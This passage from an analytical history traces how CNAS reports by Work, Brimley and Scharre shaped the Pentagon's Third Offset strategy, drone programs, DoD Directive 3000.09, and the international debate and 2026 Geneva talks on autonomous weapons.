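Work and Brimley took the idea of human-machine teaming from *Average Is Over*, a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described freestyle chess, in which players may consult any computer they like, and argued that people working with computers beat both the best people and the best computers. Work and Brimley call the game "free play" chess and predict that whoever masters "free play" combat will probably dominate the battlefield. In his 2015 speech, Work added the best-known example, a 2005 freestyle tournament that two amateurs won with three personal computers.

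The grandmasters whom the amateurs beat in that tournament were using computers too, so the result mainly showed that the amateurs were better at directing theirs. It does not show that adding a person will always improve a machine. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded from it that a good process for working with a machine can matter more than the strength of the player or the computer, which is a useful lesson for anyone who trains soldiers.

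In chess itself, teams of people and computers have lost almost all their advantage over computers alone. Programs are now so strong that even a world champion can rarely correct them, and a person who overrules one in a game at normal speed will usually make its play worse. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. Correspondence chess still lets players consult computers for days over a move, and at the top level almost every game is now a draw. The teams probably had a clear lead for no more than about fifteen years, and that period was ending when the report appeared.

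War is harder for computers than chess. Chess players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games. In war the enemy hides and lies, governments change their aims, and there are few past cases to learn from. Work and Brimley relied on this difference elsewhere in the report. They expected people to keep an advantage in tasks that need context or judgment, but expected such tasks to become fewer as AI improved. This argument is better than the chess analogy but less comforting, because it implies that people may stop being useful at different times for different tasks. Judging whether a crowd is hostile is far from that point, but missile defense is already close to it. Work noted that Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and automatically holds fire on those heading for empty ground.

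The report also used "free play" for two different things: a person and a computer making a decision together, and crewed and uncrewed vehicles operating together, as in the Navy squadrons that fly P-8 patrol aircraft with drones. Chess is evidence only about the first. A P-8 crew benefits from a drone that searches another stretch of ocean even if the drone's software gives poor advice. By December 2015, Work had separated the two ideas, which made the strategy clearer. Combat teaming, the second idea, can still be useful even though human-machine teams have declined in chess.

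Whether those teams remain useful matters more for Work's claim about national advantage. He predicted that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, would try to automate war completely, while Americans who had grown up with computers in a democracy would get more out of their machines. If machines come to work just as well without human help, full automation becomes the better choice and this advantage disappears. When a journalist asked whether any American advantage would last, Work said only that its people would give the country a marked lead at the start.

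### How much came from CNAS

There is good evidence that the 2014 report mattered to the Third Offset. Gentile and colleagues write that in many ways its last section "stands as a summary of the Third Offset." They call Work's year at CNAS formative, and Work told them it gave him the distance he needed from the Pentagon. Their history is more independent than the CNAS foreword, but the Pentagon's joint history office paid for it. They also had to rely heavily on interviews with Work and his colleagues, which they advise readers to treat with skepticism.

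The same history shows that much of the strategy came from outside the program. Work credited the term "offset", and the idea of a third in the series, to Paul Kaminski, who had helped lead the development of stealth aircraft. Work had watched a video of a talk by Kaminski, dated 22 January 2014, the day CNAS published the report. The report mentions America's Cold War "technological offset strategy" but does not propose a third one. Gentile and colleagues also say that a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, convinced Work that autonomy would be a key component of the strategy and perhaps the main one. This is hard to accept in full, because Work had put autonomy at the center of his forecast in January 2014 and the board published its study in June 2016. More likely, the study gave official support to something he already believed.

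Many of the report's ideas were older still. In an endnote, Work and Brimley trace much of their thinking on guided weapons to a year of discussions in 2006 between Work and Barry Watts, a colleague at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank. The wargames that followed Vickers's 1993 paper had included uncrewed vehicles with some autonomy in the air, on land and at sea. Work co-wrote studies of drones for aircraft carriers in 2007 and 2008. At his confirmation hearing for the Navy post in 2009, he told senators that the country was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies".

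These older ideas had other routes to the Pentagon besides CNAS. After Work learned that the White House would nominate him, he met Kaminski, the former Defense Secretary William Perry and Andrew Marshall, the head of the Office of Net Assessment. Once in office he discussed the strategy with Vickers, who was by then the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Above all, Work wrote the report and then ran the policy, so the similarities between them may only show that he kept his opinions. He would probably have pursued much the same policy if CNAS had never published the report. The center made a real contribution by giving him a year to think, a capable co-author and a public statement of his ideas that others could use, but "intellectual foundation" overstates that contribution.

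CNAS also took these ideas to Congress and a wider circle of defense specialists. It ran "Beyond Offset" with War on the Rocks, publishing essays on how the United States could keep its technical lead. On 3 November 2015 Scharre testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he described future war as a set of contests, such as hiding against finding and hitting against intercepting. But Work had started planning inside the Pentagon in mid-2014, so these efforts came too late to originate the strategy, though they could develop it or build support for it.

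The part of the strategy that succeeded most clearly owed the least to the forecast about robots. Gentile and colleagues at RAND judge that Work's main achievement was to make the Pentagon treat China and Russia as competitors and work more closely with technology companies. The 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted both ideas, although they admit that nobody can prove a direct link. The 2014 report stressed commercial technology, but it called direct war with advanced states unlikely and recommended robots for every kind of conflict, including counterinsurgency. Gentile and colleagues decline to judge whether AI and autonomous vehicles would ever offset Chinese and Russian strengths.

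### What was funded and what survived

Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation* dates the strategy's official launch to the 2016 budget request, over a year after Hagel's speech. The strategy first had substantial money then, about $18 billion over five years, including $3.6 billion in fiscal 2017. Work had warned that most of the early money would go to wargames, experiments and demonstrations. The armed services resisted even this because they feared losing brigades, squadrons and ships to new technology.

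The best-known demonstration took place in October 2016, when three Navy fighters released 103 Perdix drones over California. The drones, each small enough to hold in one hand, flew in formation without a leader and adjusted when some dropped out. Perdix did not grow out of Scharre's reports, though it resembles the swarm he described. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed it several years before the test, and the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which ran the test, dates from 2012. The Third Offset did help the office grow. The office's budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016, according to a source cited by Gentile and colleagues.

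Project Maven has a much clearer connection to Work. He set it up in a memo of 26 April 2017 to have AI search drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The panel he had created to coordinate the Third Offset supervised the project. Google left after its employees protested in 2018, which was awkward for a strategy that depended on commercial companies. Maven later grew into a general system for combining intelligence and finding targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its Maven contract with the software company Palantir to about $1.3 billion.

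The strategy's name did not last as long. Robert Work left office in July 2017, and his successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the coordinating panel only once before it stopped meeting in mid-2018. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* noted in December 2017 that Secretary of Defense James Mattis supported innovation but did not use the term. The Defense Innovation Unit, which Secretary Ashton Carter had opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, became permanent. It bought commercial technology in small amounts and took about 60 days on average to go from a request to a contract. Its early projects included a small drone that could enter a building ahead of Navy commandos and map the rooms.

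The same unit, which came directly out of the Third Offset period, ran Replicator. Hicks announced the program in August 2023, with the goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. The Pentagon later moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Hicks knew the Third Offset strategy well, having co-written an assessment of it at another think tank in 2017, and Replicator closely resembles what Work, Brimley and Scharre had proposed. But by 2023 the war in Ukraine had shown the value of cheap drones, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that CNAS inspired the program.

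The connection to later programs is even looser. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, which fits Work's description of combat teaming. Two competing prototypes first flew in 2025. That July, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to give every squad small, expendable drones by the end of fiscal 2026. In December the Pentagon set out a plan to spend about $1 billion on more than 300,000 small attack drones by early 2028, starting with 30,000 at around $5,000 each. Ukraine could already make 300,000 drones in about a month.

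In his CNAS speech of December 2015, Work said that if an uncrewed system was not the first thing through the door of a breach in ten years, "then shame on us". Ten years later, the Army was still working to get drones to its squads.

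## The program in the debate over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Work and Brimley wrote in 2014 that engineers could already build such weapons for some kinds of target in relatively uncluttered surroundings. Their example was Israel's Harpy drone, whose radar targets are easy to recognize because they transmit. But the swarms they described would jam and deceive the enemy on their own, then send the positions of targets to human controllers "who can authorize lethal engagements". They also predicted that the number of cases needing a human in the loop would "likely shrink over time".

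These statements are compatible if the swarm passage describes an early stage and the prediction a later one, but Work and Brimley did not explain them that way. They expected swarms to win partly by reacting much faster than people can, and they gave fragile communication links as a reason for autonomy. A swarm that must wait for approval loses some of that speed, and it cannot attack at all if it loses its link. Two of their main arguments for swarms are therefore also arguments for removing the approval step. They proposed no rule for deciding which choices should stay with people.

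### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Work and Brimley wrote that Pentagon guidelines "direct that a human be in the loop for offensive lethal force decisions". DoD Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense, contains no such rule. It requires weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that no single level of judgment suits every situation. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. One of Work and Brimley's endnotes is closer to the directive's text, describing it as restricting lethal autonomy outside narrow, supervised defensive roles.

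The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. This category includes homing missiles that lock on after launch. Human-supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, who can intervene to stop an engagement, while other autonomous weapons have the human out of the loop.

Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the armed services could develop semi-autonomous weapons without special approval, but an uncrewed craft that lost its data link could not pick new targets. By this standard, a Ukrainian drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose is semi-autonomous. The services also did not need special approval for supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as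 targets. The same exemption covered autonomous weapons that used non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything else needed approval from two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary, a post Work held from 2014 to 2017, could waive this review in an urgent case.

Much of the directive is about preventing accidents. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the directive's definition of an "unintended engagement", which covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The listed causes include jamming, decoys, supply chain tampering and unforeseen situations. The directive does not settle whether it is wrong in principle for a machine to choose whom to kill. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, described the policy in 2013 as in effect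 a temporary moratorium. Like Work and Brimley, the group overstated how strict the policy was.

Scharre worked on the directive before he joined CNAS, so it was not a result of the program. The directive influenced the program, because he brought its categories with him.

### Defining autonomy and human control

CNAS continued this work in its Ethical Autonomy project, which Scharre directed. His main co-author was Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania whom Work and Brimley thank in their report.

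In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz argued that people used "autonomy" to mean three things: how much a human supervises a machine, how sophisticated the machine is, and which task it performs by itself. A landmine is simple but explodes without anyone's approval, while a drone with advanced navigation software may fire only when its pilot decides to. They proposed calling a weapon autonomous if it is meant to engage targets that no person has specifically decided to attack. At least 30 countries already had supervised defensive weapons that fit this description, so a ban on all autonomous weapons would have covered systems that navies had used for decades.

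Their second paper that year, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, adopted a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three conditions for such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must also have done enough to make control effective. The conditions are reasonable, but they don't specify how much information is enough, and governments disagree about this.

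Software that recommends targets has complicated the debate. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom a program called Lavender had marked for attack. Israel's military replied that its analysts verify targets independently. Under both the directive and the CNAS definition, such a program does not make a weapon autonomous, because a person approves each strike, however brief the check. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

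Scholars writing in the *European Journal of International Security* in 2025 made a more basic criticism, that thinking in terms of swarms itself weakens human control. The concern is reasonable, because an operator who gives one goal to a hundred drones does not choose each target, and the control models that best survive jamming are also the hardest for a commander to predict. Scharre's suggestion that one member of a swarm's crew approve the use of force would help, but only while the communications link works and the attack is slow enough for that person to examine each target.

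### How one fault spreads

Scharre made his most important argument about safety in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). If a person approves every attack, a faulty weapon will usually make only one mistake before someone notices. An autonomous weapon with the same fault can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition or someone stops it. Other weapons with the same software may fail at the same time, and Scharre warned that large numbers of them could attack their own side.

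Drones that share software can all fail at once. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the faults are independent, about ten drones will go wrong, and very rarely more than 20. If all the drones share one flaw that has a 1 percent chance of appearing, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance of no errors and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. A few successful trials would probably not reveal the flaw, and an enemy who found it could trigger it on purpose.

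The faster a malfunctioning weapon fires, the more damage it does before anyone can intervene. If it fires every five seconds and its operator needs a minute to recognize the problem and shut it down, it will fire about 12 times. A drone that destroys itself in its first attack cannot attack again, so the main danger from a swarm of such drones is that many will fail at once.

Scharre wanted people to act as a fail-safe, but his own evidence shows that human supervision can fail. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The human crews had little time to react and trusted the system's information. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate are a useful second safeguard because they do not depend on a quick human reaction.

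### Crises between machines

Work and Brimley worried that uncrewed systems would make crises harder to manage. Crewed ships, submarines and aircraft had operated near each other for decades, and their governments had developed habits that helped prevent clashes, but no such habits existed for drones. In September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew toward the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan sent up F-15 fighters, and both governments made heated statements about using force. Work and Brimley thought similar encounters between autonomous systems would carry a high risk of miscalculation.

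The case supports them only in part. It shows that neither side had a settled rule for treating a drone, but it did not lead to fighting. It also offers little evidence of how autonomous machines would react to each other, because Japan responded with piloted aircraft. Later incidents suggest that having no crew can make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and opponents may be more willing to shoot at them.

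Scharre's later work concentrated on what happens when machines respond directly to other machines. Two programs that each follow a sensible rule can produce an absurd result together. In 2011 one bookseller's software set the price of a biology book at about 1.27 times a competitor's, while the competitor's software set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book eventually reached more than $23 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent, and they fell and recovered in well under an hour. A five-second halt in one important futures market helped stop the fall, but Scharre worried about a "flash war", in which there would be no exchange to call a halt.

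Direct evidence about this danger is scarce because armies have not yet faced each other with large autonomous forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A single game can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed practical measures in a 2021 CNAS paper, *AI and International Stability*. The most relevant to the Senkaku problem was an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid collisions. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of some areas. Governments could adopt such rules without giving up any weapon, but rules about behavior are useful only if the software reliably follows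 them.

### The case for a ban and the case against it

Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition launched publicly in 2013, want a treaty requiring human control. They argue that machines cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that there may be no one responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. Many supporters also object to any machine, however accurate, deciding that a person should die.

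Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson, two American law professors, argued in 2013 that a ban would not work because autonomy would arrive in small steps and a treaty could not draw a clear line. They also argued that a ban might prevent weapons that protected civilians better than soldiers do. They preferred to apply the existing laws of war and develop standards gradually. Two days after Work and Brimley's report came out, Waxman (2014) used it to support this position in *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*. He drew on its points that private companies were developing much of the technology for civilian purposes and that the human role would vary with the mission. He also wished the report had included more policy recommendations and more on crisis stability.

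Waxman's post clearly shows that a participant in the treaty debate used the program's work, but his conclusion goes further than the report. Although commercial development makes components hard to control, governments can still prohibit certain uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chemical weapons even though many of their ingredients have civilian uses.

The military argument for autonomy is strongest for defense. A ship's radar may not detect a missile flying just above the sea until it is about 28 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, the missile arrives in roughly 90 seconds, and at three times that speed, in about 30. A crew facing several such missiles may not have time to approve every shot, which is why the directive exempts this kind of defense from senior review. The argument is weaker for offensive weapons, since an attacker can often choose the time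 and target in advance.

As Deputy Secretary, Work said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but that it might have to reconsider how to compete if an opponent did. By January 2021 he was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, and had become more favorable to autonomous weapons, calling it a "moral imperative" to at least explore whether they would make fewer mistakes than people. That March the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but recommended that humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle on nuclear weapons for their countries in November 2024.

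In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre took a position between Work's and the campaigners'. The book was read well beyond defense circles, and Bill Gates named it one of his five favorite books of the year. Scharre thought states were unlikely to accept a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, because they might need them against an enemy that broke the ban. He thought a ban on those that target people had better prospects, because they are less useful in a major war than weapons aimed at ships, radars or missiles. He also considered "rules of the road" and a general principle of human judgment in war. He returned to the narrower ban in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2024.

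The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, reached a similar position in 2021. It called for banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and for restricting the rest. Scharre's concerns were therefore not limited to opponents of a treaty, but the Red Cross had been working on the subject for years and may have reached its position independently.

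### The directive since 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive on 25 January 2023. Horowitz was by then running the Pentagon policy office responsible for the revision. His role is probably the closest connection between the Ethical Autonomy project and later American policy, but it rests on one person's expertise and doesn't show that the CNAS papers changed particular clauses.

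The new version grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, and added ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review, and a working group to help officials through the process. It imposed no major new limits and widened one exemption, so that supervised weapons could defend uncrewed vehicles as well as crewed ones against incoming equipment such as missiles and drones. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, notes that commanders and operators must still act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Congress has since added some oversight through a provision on notifying it of waivers under the directive, which AGORA summarizes in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

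On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. But another aim of the memorandum is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

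A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. He argued that an enemy might deliberately cause such an incident so that the host government would restrict American bases or flights. His argument closely resembles Scharre's warning about manipulated weapons, and adds a political harm to the military one. Gallego cites only the directive and the memorandum, so his letter is not evidence of CNAS influence.

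The memorandum, NSPM-11, also bars suppliers from withdrawing a deployed model on their own, so limits on the model's use depend more on the government's own rules. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

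### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts particular weapons. Scharre presented his work to the delegates in April 2015. Governments still have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

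UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign put support for a legally binding instrument at 98 states (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

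Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that support produced only a much weaker text. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on them. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

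Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both countries in his headline. He attributes the decisive objections on the last night to Russia, but says the United States also helped weaken earlier drafts. The final decision was to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

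Waxman had predicted that an agreement would be extremely difficult because governments could not settle where to draw the line. The talks have been difficult, but the last obstacle in Geneva was whether to negotiate at all. Supporters of a treaty could now write one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither of those treaties. Five countries bordering Russia, including Poland and Finland, have since left the landmine treaty because they wanted mines for their own defense.
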